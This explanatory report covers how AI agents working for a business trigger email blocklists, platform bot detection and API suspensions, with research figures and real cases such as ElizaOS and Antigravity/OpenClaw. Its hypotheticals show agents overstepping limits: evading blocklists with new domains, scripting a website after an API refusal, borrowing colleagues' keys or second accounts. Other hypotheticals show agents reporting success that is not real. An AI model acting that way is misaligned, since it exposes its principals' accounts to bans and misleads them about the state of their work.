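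A company can't solve this by deleting the traps from its list, because their owners never reveal them. *What Spamtraps Tell Us* (2025), by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, treats traps as clues to where the addresses came from. Traps that never belonged to a user suggest a purchased list, while recycled ones suggest that someone has revived old contacts. The consultancy recommends removing every address whose owner did not sign up, which would mean all 400 in the furniture maker's campaign.

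### From a domain to its IP addresses

A Domain Blocklist entry also covers the domain's subdomains. Filters can look up the domains in a message's links and contact addresses as well as the sender's own. Spamhaus shares the list's data with its other systems, so a domain listing can lead to an IP listing. Customer.io's *Spamhaus blocklist listings* (2026) warns that a block on a wider network can follow.

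Blocks on whole networks depend largely on how the network's owner handles spammers. Spamhaus may extend an SBL entry to neighbouring ranges, or to an entire network, if the owner ignores its notices for a long time or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back. A single campaign by a small company's agent is unlikely to cause such a wide block unless the hosting company is already in trouble with Spamhaus.

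An agent whose mail starts to bounce may register more domains to get around the listing. Spamhaus gives unknown domains a poor reputation by default. It also watches for "snowshoe" spam, in which a sender spreads mail across many frequently changing domains and IP addresses, and treats any domain that behaves this way as a spammer's. An agent with permission to buy domains could turn one listing into several within a day. Customer.io does let its customers send from a second domain while they resolve a listing, but they must increase its sending volume gradually, as with any new domain.

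### Getting off a list

Most entries on Spamhaus's Domain Blocklist expire on their own once the activity behind them stops. A domain's owner can request earlier removal by looking up the domain on Spamhaus's website. If Spamhaus approves, the entry disappears within minutes, although some mail servers may take up to 24 hours to register the change. The automated system can list the domain again if it detects the same problem, and Spamhaus may block people who use the website's form excessively.

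For CSS, Spamhaus grants a limited number of removals with no questions asked, but it relists the address immediately if the problem continues. Suppose the furniture maker's owner discovers a CSS entry while the weekly supplier campaign is still running and tells the agent to fix it. The agent submits the form, checks that the entry is gone and reports success. Spamhaus relists the address after the next batch of emails, and the agent submits the form again. After a few rounds, the agent has used up the removals the company might need once it fixes the underlying problem. Ending the campaign would normally be enough to clear the entry in three days.

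People also request removal from a blocklist before they know why they were listed. In *Slightly OT*, a mailing-list reply, Betts (2024) responded to an administrator who had twice applied to have an office's address removed from the XBL and CSS, only to see it listed again. The administrator had checked the setup carefully but could not find the cause. Betts suggested starting with the timestamp of the listing, which an administrator can compare with the network's logs. An agent could do this kind of investigation well, provided its task is to find the cause rather than to get the address removed.

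Spamhaus scrutinizes domain removals more closely than CSS removals. Customer.io says that Spamhaus reviews domain requests by hand, which can take from a few hours to several days, and is likely to reject a request if the sender has not dealt with the cause. Typical conditions for removal include cleaning up the mailing list and asking new subscribers to confirm by email that they want to join. An agent should check that the company has done these things before telling Spamhaus that it has. In slides from a talk, Spamhaus (2024) lists dishonesty about a fix as one trigger for escalation, though it describes escalation as rare and a last resort.

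Only the network or hosting company responsible for an IP address can get it off Spamhaus's SBL, so if a company rents its server, a removal request from its agent will fail however well the agent writes it. Spamhaus also sends its notice to the network or host, so the company renting the server might not hear about the entry until its mail bounces. Spamhaus never charges for removal and calls any offer to remove an entry for a fee a scam. An agent with the company's credit card and instructions to solve the problem today might well accept such an offer.

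Neither Spamhaus's rules for the Domain Blocklist nor Customer.io's advice mentions a listing caused by an AI agent. The reason to expect such listings is therefore how the lists work, not a traced example. Tracing a listing to an agent would be hard because an entry identifies an address or a domain, not the program that wrote the mail, and Spamhaus does not provide samples of the spam behind CSS entries. The best evidence would be the company's own record of what its agent sent and when.

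### Shared and second-hand addresses

Internet providers often reassign IP addresses, and Spamhaus acknowledges that a person can receive one that is on CSS because of its previous user. If an agent starts a cloud server, sends a bulk mailing from it and shuts it down the next day, the next customer to get its IP address may inherit the CSS entry, while the damage to the domain stays with the agent's principal.

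A sender can also be listed because of someone else's spam. For IPv6, the newer type of address, CSS lists blocks called /64s instead of single addresses. A /64 normally belongs to one customer, but some hosting companies divide it among several, and then one customer's spam gets them all listed. Spamhaus advises affected customers to ask the hosting company for a separate block. Companies that use a mailing service may also share a single sending IP address. Customer.io, one such service, monitors its shared addresses for listings but leaves customers to monitor their own domains.

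The main measurements of blocklistings that affect people who inherit or share an IP address date from 2020, well before companies gave agents their own servers. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) examined 151 public blocklists and found reused addresses on 53% to 60% of them, with roughly 30,600 to 45,100 such listings in total. A single listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days.

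The figure of 78 is an extreme. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reports that 68% of the cases involved only two users. The researchers counted only BitTorrent users who shared an address, so the true numbers were probably higher. About 77% of listings for addresses that providers reassign from customer to customer ended within two days, compared with 60% for addresses that several users shared at once and 42% for all listed addresses.

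*Mitigating Spam Using Spatio-Temporal Reputation*, by West, Aviv and colleagues, recorded changes to three Spamhaus lists every 30 minutes during 2009. About 80% of XBL entries lasted five days or very close to it. Of the addresses that came off the lists, 26% were back within 10 days and 47% within 10 weeks. Most spam at the time came from networks of infected computers whose owners often didn't know about the infection, so these rates are a poor guide to what will happen to a company that knows what its agent did and has stopped it.

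West and colleagues also tested the lists on mail that a university received from outside between August and December 2009. Judged against a commercial spam filter's verdicts, the lists caught 91.0% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.74% of the legitimate mail. The errors fall unevenly, because a wrongly listed company can have its mail blocked by every server that relies on the list, while most other companies lose none.

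The study also found that spammers' addresses tended to cluster, and that a filter that took account of nearby listings caught up to half of the spam that the blocklists missed. Filter designers therefore have good reason to distrust an address near many listed ones, even though parts of one heavily listed network in Uzbekistan had no listings.

### Websites that check blocklists

An IP address with a bad email record can also be blocked on the web. Some websites consult the SBL and XBL to keep out comment spammers, click fraud and programs that harvest email addresses. USC Information Sciences Institute's *The Block Busters* describes innocent visitors who can't get into a site because their IP address is on a list. An agent working from an office with an XBL entry could be blocked from some sites on its first visit, and so could everyone else in the office.

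Spamhaus warns websites not to use the PBL in this way, because it covers huge numbers of ordinary home and office connections. Its DROP list is much harsher, and network operators use it to block all traffic from whole ranges of addresses. Jeroen (2026), writing on a network operators' mailing list, called it "a very rough hammer" and recommended that a person review new entries before applying them. DROP entries rarely change, so a network has to behave very badly to be listed. An agent's mistakes are unlikely to be enough, but an agent that rents the cheapest server it can find might end up with an address in a listed range.

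Heavy web browsing alone should not put an address on CSS, which uses only evidence from mail traffic. The XBL is broader and includes machines that take part in brute-force attacks, so an agent that tries many passwords on a login page might look like one of those machines. Sites can also refuse an address because of the requests it sends. For example, Spamhaus's own lookup page is for manual use only, and Spamhaus firewalls addresses that appear to query it with automated tools. If the furniture maker's agent checked every few minutes whether the delisting had gone through, it could lock the whole office out of the page where the company has to request removal.

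## How online platforms flag and restrict accounts run by agents

Mailbox providers and blocklist operators judge an agent mainly by the messages it sends. Platforms such as social networks and advertising managers (websites where companies buy and adjust their ads) can monitor much more, because the agent works inside the principal's account and every action passes through the platform's servers. The platform uses signals from this activity to estimate how likely the account is to be automated or abusive, and may then take an *enforcement action*, anything from an extra check to a permanent ban.

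### What a platform can observe

Before the page loads, the platform can look up whether the visitor's IP address belongs to a home, an office or a data centre. It also receives a list of the encryption methods the visitor's software supports, which is sent to set up an encrypted connection and differs between programs. Once the page loads, a script can read details such as the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. Together, these details form a *browser fingerprint*, which is often close to unique and still works if the visitor deletes all cookies.

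An account's behaviour can also suggest that an agent is running it. Google's reCAPTCHA, a common test for bots, considers cursor movements and browsing habits (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). A social network can also see how quickly a logged-in account acts, at what hours, and how often it repeats the same text. Other users provide further evidence when they report posts and messages. X, formerly Twitter, defines spam as "unsolicited, repeated actions" that affect other accounts (de Wolfe, *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*).

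Each of these signals has innocent explanations. Night-shift workers post at 3 a.m., and a customer service team may paste the same sentence into fifty replies. A platform therefore has to combine signals.

Where the agent runs also affects how it looks to the platform. A cloud agent visits from its provider's computers. An agent in the user's own browser has the user's IP address and may also have the user's cookies, so it looks more like the user. The drawback is that anything the platform records about the agent's address or browser is also a record about the ones the user relies on every day.

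### How well detection works

Fayolle and colleagues measured how well a website can recognise agents from a single visit. In January and February 2026, they sent six web agents, older automation tools and human visitors to websites built for the experiment. One site had no defences, and nine others had one or more, such as a CAPTCHA or a bot filter from the internet company Cloudflare. A visit succeeded if the visitor got past any defences and submitted a short form with a code from the live page. The researchers collected usable records of 1,383 visits.

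They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to name the tool behind each visit. They left out the simplest scrapers, trained the classifier on 80% of the remaining 1,370 visits and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results:

| Evidence given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection only | 45.4% |
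| IP address and network only | 59.6% |
| Connection, IP address and network | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint only | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

With about 274 visits in the test set, 99.3% means roughly two mistakes. Using the browser fingerprint alone would produce about 19, and the paper reports that the confusion was between two modes of the same agent, BrowserUse.

Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise because they run on standardised machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the experiment did, and it identified itself in its requests. Agents on the researchers' own computers shared an IP address and often a connection pattern with the human visitors, so the classifier needed the browser fingerprint to tell them apart. Some agents also offer a "stealth" mode meant to make them look human, but these modes often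 made them easier to detect because the altered details contradicted one another. A company that turns one on could therefore make its account look worse.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and one version of Anthropic's Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the experiment, even though they could be identified as agents from their fingerprints. A successful visit is therefore poor evidence that the website mistook the agent for a person.

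The 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how often a platform would mistake a person for an agent. All the human visits came from two Linux computers, and the local agents ran on the same two. This helped isolate the effect of the agent software, but real users have far more varied devices, browser extensions and habits. Even a low error rate would affect many people on a large platform. X has about 300 million monthly users, so a system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of them would flag 300,000 people.

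Social networks have evidence that the experiment left out. Fayolle and colleagues looked at single visits and did not analyse behaviour over time, but they cite a study by Wang and others which suggests that behaviour gives stronger signals than browser fingerprints alone. A platform may have years of behaviour recorded for an established account, including from before the agent began using it. The agents are also changing, and several changed noticeably during the few months of the research.

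### From suspicion to suspension

X uses a combination of heuristics and machine learning to detect violations automatically, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as a cap on replies per hour. A machine learning system can weigh many signals at once, so it might flag an account that stays under every cap. Because no single action would have caused the flag, the account holder would have trouble working out what went wrong.

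The mildest response is usually a check that a person should be able to pass. Such a check can stop an agent without formally refusing it. In the experiment, Cloudflare's Turnstile left ChatGPT Agent on a verification page indefinitely, and the agent sometimes gave up. An agent that meets such a check while using its principal's account should tell the principal, because the platform may have become suspicious.

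A platform can also leave an account open but show its posts to fewer people. X may filter an account out of search if the account makes search worse for others, for instance by posting many duplicate links, according to X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors*. If X did this to the furniture maker, the agent could keep posting a photo of a new table every morning and reporting each post as a success, while people who searched for oak tables no longer found the posts.

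Other penalties affect income or access to software. X threatened to stop accounts from earning revenue for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. It can also slow, suspend or end a developer's access to its API, the official interface through which programs use the service. Account suspension is more severe, and permanent suspension is the worst outcome. Milder penalties do not necessarily come first. X lists permanent suspension as a possible result of automating its website and does not mention a warning.

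### What X permits

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make account holders ultimately responsible for what connected applications do with their accounts. If an application breaks the rules, X may filter the account's posts from search or suspend the account. Developers must describe the automated actions to the user and get their express consent, because permission to access an account doesn't by itself count as permission to act through it. If a developer fails to do this, X can still act against the user's account.

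X allows many kinds of automation. An account may automatically post news, weather data or other information that the account's owner has the right to publish. One person may run several automated accounts for related purposes, provided they don't duplicate each other. X gives the example of accounts that announce when the Hubble Space Telescope is passing over different cities. X also allows automated reposts in moderation.

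The rules are much stricter about contact with other people:

- An automated reply or mention requires a clear sign beforehand that the recipient wants it. Following the account isn't enough, and neither is using a particular keyword in a post.
- The account may send only one automated reply per interaction, and must offer an easy way to opt out.
- Automated direct messages also need an invitation, even if the recipient's settings allow messages from anyone.
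- Any bot that uses AI to write replies needs X's explicit written approval in advance.
- Automated likes are forbidden altogether, as is following or unfollowing accounts in bulk.

X also enforces part of this in software. Since February 23, 2026, it has let most developers post a reply through the API only if the author of the original post mentions or quotes their account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The limit covers the free and ordinary paid plans, but not enterprise customers.

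A persistent agent can put its user's account at risk by working around the API limit. Suppose the furniture maker's agent tries to answer someone's question about oak tables through the API, and X refuses the request. The refusal does the company almost no harm. But if the agent treats it as a technical fault and posts the same reply by operating the website in a browser, it breaks the rule against scripting the site, and X may suspend the account permanently. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires developers to use only the official API and to label automated accounts.

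LinkedIn's user agreement has long barred the use of bots and other unauthorised automated methods to add contacts or send messages. An agent that sends connection requests from a salesperson's account therefore breaks the agreement with its first request, even if the recipient is well chosen. Meta's terms have for years forbidden automated data collection from its products without prior permission. Meta offers advertisers an official API for managing campaigns, and an agent that uses it with permission is less likely to break those terms than one that reads campaign results by clicking through the advertising manager in a browser.

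### The warning from X's head of product

In February 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a crackdown that went further than the written rules. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner is only experimenting. A company that tests an agent on a spare account could therefore lose its main one.

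Taken literally, the warning would cover the Hubble accounts, which have nobody tapping on a screen. Yet the rules that X updated two months later still use them as an example of permitted automation. Bier most likely meant programs that operate accounts the way a person would, rather than labelled accounts that post through the API. But he didn't make that exception in the quoted warning, and a company that relies on it is trusting X's detection systems to tell the two apart.

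Bier gave a fuller reason in July, when X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. He wrote in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal that X exists to provide "an authentic pulse on humanity" and that using AI to engage with people without a human in the loop runs counter to that. His objection is to automated conversation itself, so it applies even when an agent's replies are polite and accurate.

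### Harmful, forbidden or merely suspicious

A platform may restrict an account run by an agent because the agent bothered people, because it broke a rule against automation without bothering anyone, or because it did something legitimate that looked like abuse. The account holder may receive the same notice in all three cases, but needs to respond differently to each.

**The activity harms others.** The furniture maker asks its agent to find customers on X. The agent searches for posts that mention dining tables and replies to 200 of them with a link to the company's website. Some of the posts are complaints about a broken table, and one is about a family argument over dinner. Several people report the unsolicited replies. The agent has broken X's ban on replies based on keyword searches. The ban exists because people dislike such replies, so the company would deserve some of the blame even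 without it, and the remedy is to stop sending them.

**The activity is harmless but forbidden.** The company's agent posts the week's opening hours on X every Monday by opening the site in a browser, typing the text and clicking the button. X may permanently suspend the account for this, even though the same post made at the same time through the API would probably be fine and would look identical to readers. X also forbids automated likes, though a customer would probably be pleased if the agent liked their photo of a new table.

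Rules this blunt are reasonably defensible, because a platform can't easily judge the intentions behind millions of automated accounts, and a program that posts opening hours through a browser could later post scams the same way. An official API lets the platform set limits and cut off one application without suspending the people who use it. But the rules also hurt harmless users who don't know about them, and an agent's user may not know whether it used the API or a browser.

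**The activity breaks no rule but resembles abuse.** The company discovers a fault in one of its chairs, and 60 worried customers write to it on X. The agent drafts an individual answer to each, and an employee checks the drafts and posts them herself from her phone in twenty minutes. Every recipient asked for a reply. But the account normally posts once a day, and it has suddenly sent 60 replies that mention the same chair and contain the same link. A system looking for reply spam could easily flag the account.

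Advertising accounts carry a similar risk. An authorised agent might log in from a data centre at night, triple the budget and launch thirty new ads before a holiday sale. A thief with a stolen password might do the same, so a platform might freeze the account to protect the advertiser from what looks like theft. The freeze would then stop the advertiser from promoting the sale.

Only this last kind of restriction is a *false positive*, meaning an enforcement action against an account that broke no rule. False positives also affect people who don't use agents. Cubbins (2026) reported in May that some very active X users said the platform had flagged them as bots. An agent that helps an honest employee work faster can therefore make the employee's account more likely to be flagged too.

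### The suspension of ElizaOS

The best-known dispute over agents on a social network involves X's suspension of accounts belonging to Eliza Labs and its founder, Shaw Walters, in June 2025. Eliza Labs, a startup, makes ElizaOS, an open-source platform for building and running AI agents. In the same wave, X suspended dozens of accounts connected with memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet trends. The reason was unclear at the time, according to The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s*, and X did not answer the outlet's questions before publication. Some people in the industry suspected that the accounts had broken X's API rules or misused its livestreams.

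Eliza Labs sued X in a federal court in San Francisco that August. It alleged that X had approached it in 2024 to discuss agents, learned a great deal about its technology and plans, suspended it, and then launched copycat products, as reported in RTÉ's *Musk's X hit with antitrust lawsuit by software startup Eliza Labs*. Eliza Labs also alleged that X had demanded $50,000 a month for an enterprise licence to stay on the platform. The complaint called this demand a "pretextual barrier" meant to keep out small developers and open-source competitors, according to MLex (2025), a legal news service.

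X had also sent Eliza Labs a cease-and-desist order. Squiffs reported in *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s X* that the company said it complied and still did not get its accounts back. If that is true, fixing the problem a platform complains about does not guarantee reinstatement.

The courts never decided why X suspended the accounts. In October 2025, a California judge moved the case to Texas because X's terms of service specify where users must sue (MLex, *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas*, 2025). Eliza Labs then asked to drop its claims permanently, and the Texas court granted the request (MLex, *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court*, 2025). MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that both companies agreed to the dismissal. An agreed dismissal does not establish that X acted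 lawfully or that Eliza Labs broke the rules.

The suspended accounts could plausibly have broken X's rules. Ecosyste.ms' *agent-twitter-client* reproduces the instructions for an early piece of ElizaOS software that could log in with an account's username and password, without X's API. X forbids this kind of automation. But the instructions don't show how the suspended accounts were operating in June 2025, and even if they broke the rules, X could also have had the commercial motive that Eliza Labs alleged.

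The harm from the suspension is clearer than its cause. Eliza Labs said losing its accounts damaged its relationship with customers and slowed its growth. A startup that finds its users on one social network depends heavily on its standing there, and it can't transfer its followers to a competing network. The platform also suspended Walters's own account, so he could not carry on there under his own name.

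### Why platforms automate enforcement, and what happens on appeal

Platforms automate enforcement largely because of the number of accounts involved. X told British MPs that it had suspended more than 800 million accounts in one year for breaking its rules on manipulation, de Wolfe reports. At that rate, about 2.2 million a day, X would need more than 4,500 moderators working eight hours every day to spend one minute on each account. Many of these accounts were presumably fakes that software had created in bulk. An X executive told the MPs that people try to build inauthentic networks every day, and named Russia as the most prolific state doing so. Slower enforcement would give those networks more time to reach real users.

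Money also motivates spammers, as Bier said when he announced the removal of the chatbot accounts. A spammer who loses one account can open another, so platforms have a reason to act quickly and look for connections between accounts. A policy designed to wear down spammers is much harsher on a company like the furniture maker, which has one account, under its real name, and cannot treat it as disposable.

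Appeals are meant to correct these mistakes, but it is difficult for account holders to explain why a decision was wrong if the notice doesn't identify the offending behaviour. In 2026, users of X complained of vague suspension notices and instant rejections of their appeals, according to another PiunikaWeb report. Some received emails saying that X had restored their accounts when it had not. One user said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months.

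An instant rejection suggests that software handled the appeal as well as the original decision. If the second system relies on the same signals as the first, it will tend to repeat the error, and the user can appeal many times without anyone looking at the facts. These complaints are weak evidence of how common wrongful suspensions are, because they come from the people affected, some of whom may have broken a rule, and users who got their accounts back quickly had less reason to post. Most also concern ordinary accounts, with no indication that an agent was involved.

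Appealing a suspension is harder for someone who used an agent than for someone who typed every post and can truthfully say so. The furniture maker's owner first has to find out what the agent did, whether it used the API or the website, and whether other applications had access to the account. If the agent scripted the website, "we are a real company and we never spammed anyone" may be true, but it doesn't address that violation. A better appeal would admit the violation, say that the company has disconnected the agent, and ask X to restore the account. The owner should also send it personally, because an agent that logged in to the website to submit it would be repeating the violation.

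## Suspended API keys and subscriptions, and how a penalty spreads to linked accounts

When an agent uses another company's software, it sends its principal's API key or login with each request, and the provider's server replies with a status code. Code 429 means "too many requests", usually because the account has used up a quota that will refill. Code 403 means "forbidden", which can have a trivial cause, such as a key that lacks a permission. But if the accompanying message cites the terms of service, the account has lost standing with the provider, and waiting may not help.

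Users of Google Antigravity, an app in which AI agents write and run code, can run out of quota or have their access disabled. In December 2025, free users' quotas refilled every week and paying subscribers' every five hours, so a subscriber who ran out waited at most five hours, according to Android Central's *Google Antigravity's rate limits are changing amid 'incredible' demand*. Zhang (2026), in a post on Google's developer forum titled *Google AI Ultra Subscriber*, reported paying $249.99 a month and getting a 403 error with the message "This service has been disabled in this account for violation of Terms of Service". The message invited an appeal but gave no date for the service to resume, and Zhang had to ask which policy was involved.

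A provider can suspend an account even when most of its quota is unused. In *Appeal request*, a forum thread from June 2026, several users said Google had cut them off although they had used only its official tools. One said they had never used more than 1% of their quota. Forum posts give only the user's side, and users don't always know what is running on their accounts.

### From a limit to a suspension

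Programs commonly handle errors by waiting a little longer before each retry. That works for most 429 (rate-limit) errors. After a 403 error about the terms of service, however, each retry is another automated request from an account the provider already distrusts. The agent should stop retrying and tell the principal that they need to appeal.

Workarounds are riskier than retries. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is rewriting 900 product descriptions and runs out of quota after 600. It could wait a few hours. It could also take an employee's key from a shared folder, open a second free account, or install a tool that reaches the same model through a different login. Any of these workarounds might let it finish the job that afternoon, but each may break a rule, which running out of quota does not.

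A user's appeal to Google, *Appeal for Reinstatement of Gemini CLI Access*, describes running out of Claude quota while working to a deadline in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The quota would have reset by itself, but to keep working, the user ran Gemini through an unauthorised wrapper. Google responded by restricting the user's access to Gemini CLI, its command-line coding tool.

Software can also break the rules in the background. In *Appeal*, another user says that Google suspended their access and restored it three days after they filled in a form and acknowledged its policy on third-party tools. The user had blamed OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and stopped using it with their Google login. But they had also installed an extension that displayed their Antigravity quota, and it also automatically sent messages to trigger early quota resets. It kept running, and Google suspended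 the user again for what looked like a repeat offence. In *Follow-up after 1 month*, the user was still waiting for a decision.

Zhang also lost access twice. The first time, Zhang had been running test scripts that called the service unusually often. Google restored access, but Zhang says that two or three requests to check that it worked got it disabled again on March 21. Perhaps something else was still running, as with the quota extension, although Zhang reported revoking all third-party access. Zhang suspected an oversensitive detection system. Google's forum staff did not confirm the cause in their reply, which only announced an automated unban for everyone affected by the recent suspensions over third-party tools.

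### What providers' terms forbid

In November 2026, *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues) compared the terms of 62 AI services and found that 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of five practices. The table shows how many services restrict each practice, either outright or under certain conditions, with an invented example of how an agent might do it unknowingly.

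| Practice | Services that restrict it (of 62) | How an agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Using scripts, browser automation or unofficial programs | 57 | It types prompts into a chat website because the API costs money |
| Passing the service on to other people or programs | 50 | It sets up a relay so that three office programs can use one subscription |
| Getting round usage limits or access controls | 49 | It switches to another account when the first runs out |
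| Sharing an account or its credentials | 48 | It copies one employee's login token into a colleague's tool |
| Opening extra accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 | It signs up for a second free trial |

The researchers chose these services because open-source projects had been repackaging their free access, so the figures cover chat websites and coding apps with a free tier or trial. They provide little evidence about paid developer APIs, which are designed for programs to use. For the services in the study, an agent shouldn't assume that a practice is allowed because the terms don't mention it. Twelve of the services had terms that didn't mention redistribution, but 11 of those 12 explicitly banned at least one of the other practices. The rules can also differ between editions of the same product. Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy ban redistribution in their international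 terms, but only under certain conditions in the personal editions sold in China, so an agent that reads the terms for the wrong edition can misunderstand what is allowed.

The rule against using a subscription login in another company's tool may be the easiest to break by accident. After a user logs in, a service can issue an *OAuth token*, a credential that lets a program act for the user without knowing the password. The user or the agent can copy that token into a different program, where it often works. This seems proper to the user, who has paid for the subscription and is using their own account.

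Providers object because a subscription costs the same however much of its quota the customer uses, while they usually charge for every request made with an API key. Techzine's *Google grijpt in bij zwaar gebruik van Antigravity en Gemini* reports Google's explanation that outside agents put a heavier and more continuous load on its computers than it had designed or priced the service for.

Anthropic adopted a similar rule in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in 'malicious usage'* (2026), Anthropic's compliance page barred customers from using tokens from Claude subscriptions in any other product, including the company's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. But *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (2026), a post by the blogger DeepakNess, quotes Anthropic as saying that nothing was changing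 about how customers could use the Agent SDK with its Max subscription. Customers that month could reasonably have been unsure whether the rule applied to the Agent SDK.

### The Antigravity and OpenClaw suspensions

Some OpenClaw users gave it the OAuth token from their Google Antigravity login so that it could run on Gemini models at the subscription's flat price. Others connected it to their Gmail accounts. According to VentureBeat, users from both groups said they had lost access to their Google accounts.

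Google was restricting Antigravity users by mid-February 2026. On February 23, Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google DeepMind, wrote that a massive increase in "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for everyone else, and that Google had needed a way to stop it quickly. He acknowledged that some of the restricted users hadn't known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access.

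"Malicious" seems a harsh word for the subscribers Techzine describes. They said they had stayed within the quotas they paid for and received no clear warning. Critics argued that the terms didn't explicitly forbid combining Antigravity with outside tools. Google's complaint about the load could still be fair, because a flat price only works if most customers leave much of their quota unused. But customers can't see that assumption, and Google could have blocked the outside tools with an error message before suspending anyone.

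Google said publicly that it had cut off only Antigravity. But according to a support reply that a user posted in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, the suspension also covered Gemini CLI and every other service that used the same private API. Support attributed the suspension to the use of the customer's credentials in OpenClaw "for testing purposes".

It is harder to establish whether the penalty reached whole Google accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a user's screenshot of an email saying that Google had disabled his account. The email cited a policy violation but did not mention OpenClaw. DeepakNess points to a person who said he lost his entire account after connecting Gmail to OpenClaw, without using Antigravity's servers.

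A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access* suggested how both sides could be right. When someone connects Gmail to OpenClaw, Google's security system may detect unusual activity and lock the whole account as a precaution against theft. The Antigravity team could then truthfully say that it had suspended only Antigravity, because a different system had locked the account. This is a guess, but it matches Google's later explanation of a similar case.

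On February 27, Google said it was restoring all the Antigravity accounts it had recently restricted for using third-party tools, and that users would have clear steps for restoring an account in future. It kept the rule against using such tools, and advised anyone who wanted to use Gemini with another company's coding agent to get an API key, which is billed by usage.

In *WARNING*, a post on Google's forum, Benson (2026) wrote that on March 20 he had followed instructions from Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's own models, to set up and use a program called antigravity-claude-proxy. It didn't work, so he stopped using it, but he said Google had banned his account by the next day. Another user replied that Benson, not Gemini, had agreed to the terms. Google's forum staff quoted the clause against third-party software, which gave OpenClaw as an example.

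Benson didn't post the conversation, so his story can't be checked, but it is plausible. A popular proxy will have many public instructions for a model to learn from, while the rule against using it may be recent or on a page the model never saw. Benson read the steps before he followed them, but an agent with permission to install software could follow the same advice from its own model, and its principal would first learn of the proxy when the account stopped working.

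Careful readers of the terms were also unsure what they could do. In the same thread, a retired software engineer asked whether a single skill (an add-on that gives an agent a new ability) downloaded from OpenClaw's public code would count as third-party software, and if not, how many it would take. In August, a developer had built an extension that started Google's own unmodified program and never touched the user's tokens. Before releasing it, the developer asked on the forum: *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print) from a third-party developer tool an acceptable use?*

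### How a penalty reaches other accounts

*Linked accounts* are accounts that a provider treats as belonging together, so a penalty on one can spread to the others. The link can be a shared login, payment profile, organisation or device. X needs such links to carry out its threat to suspend all associated accounts.

The owner of a linked account may not recognise the link. In *Top Roblox YouTuber IANROCKS’s channel has been suspended*, Racinowska reports that a YouTuber with 1.9 million subscribers on one of his channels complained that YouTube had mistakenly flagged an old, unrelated channel and then stopped all of his channels from earning money. Another YouTuber, Enderman, said he had lost his channel because of a secondary one that he had nothing to do with. No agent was involved in either case, but a company might have the same problem with a test account that its agent opened months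 ago and nobody remembers.

A payment profile connects services that otherwise have little in common. In *Gemini Code Assist API 403 Error*, a user quotes a message saying Google had disabled its coding assistant for a project because the billing account had violated the terms. Companies often pay for several projects through one billing account. If the furniture maker's agent broke a rule in an experimental project, the company's other projects could lose the service too, even if the agent never worked on them.

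A larger example became widely known in November 2026, when the developer and YouTuber Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his whole payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken at a FamilyMart with his Android phone. He said the freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising programme for publishers, and suspended his channel from the programme that pays YouTube creators. Sharma (2026) notes in *A Google account ban just went viral* that many people who shared the post thought he had lost his entire Google account.

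Andersen later clarified that the freeze had happened a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026). He had kept his Gmail and Google Photos but needed weeks of support cases to get payments and AdSense back. He had not been using an agent. The story is one person's account, but it shows how a single purchase could plausibly interrupt two sources of income through a shared payments account.

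Organisations can lose all their accounts at once. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic's notice cited a high volume of signals that violated its usage policy but didn't specify them. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, said he didn't know which policy the company had broken. The company could appeal only through an online form. More than 15 hours after Molina complained on X, Anthropic restored the accounts, said it had investigated the appeal, and apologised. Molina concluded that the suspension had apparently been a false positive.

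Belo's suspension shows that a provider may judge 60 people's accounts together. Nobody has said that an agent caused it, or even that the trouble began with a single employee. But if one employee had run a badly behaved agent, the other 59 would have had no way to prove that their own use was fine, because the notice didn't identify any particular use.

Most people who appeal to Anthropic are less successful. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 31 appeals. Many of the other bans may well have been correct, since people who abuse a service can also appeal. The figures don't separate companies from individuals, so Belo's odds may have been better.

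Links through devices are the hardest to demonstrate because providers rarely say what they have detected. *Google банит вайбкодеров* (2026), a Russian news report, describes two users' posts on Google's forum. One user said that Google had disabled his personal account after he signed in to Antigravity from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The other said he had installed Antigravity on two computers and changed his regional settings, and Google's support staff suggested that the system might have flagged the account as shared by several people. Developers often run agents in virtual machines to protect important files, a sensible precaution that may look to a provider like a new device in an unfamiliar place.

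### Google's mistaken suspension in November 2026

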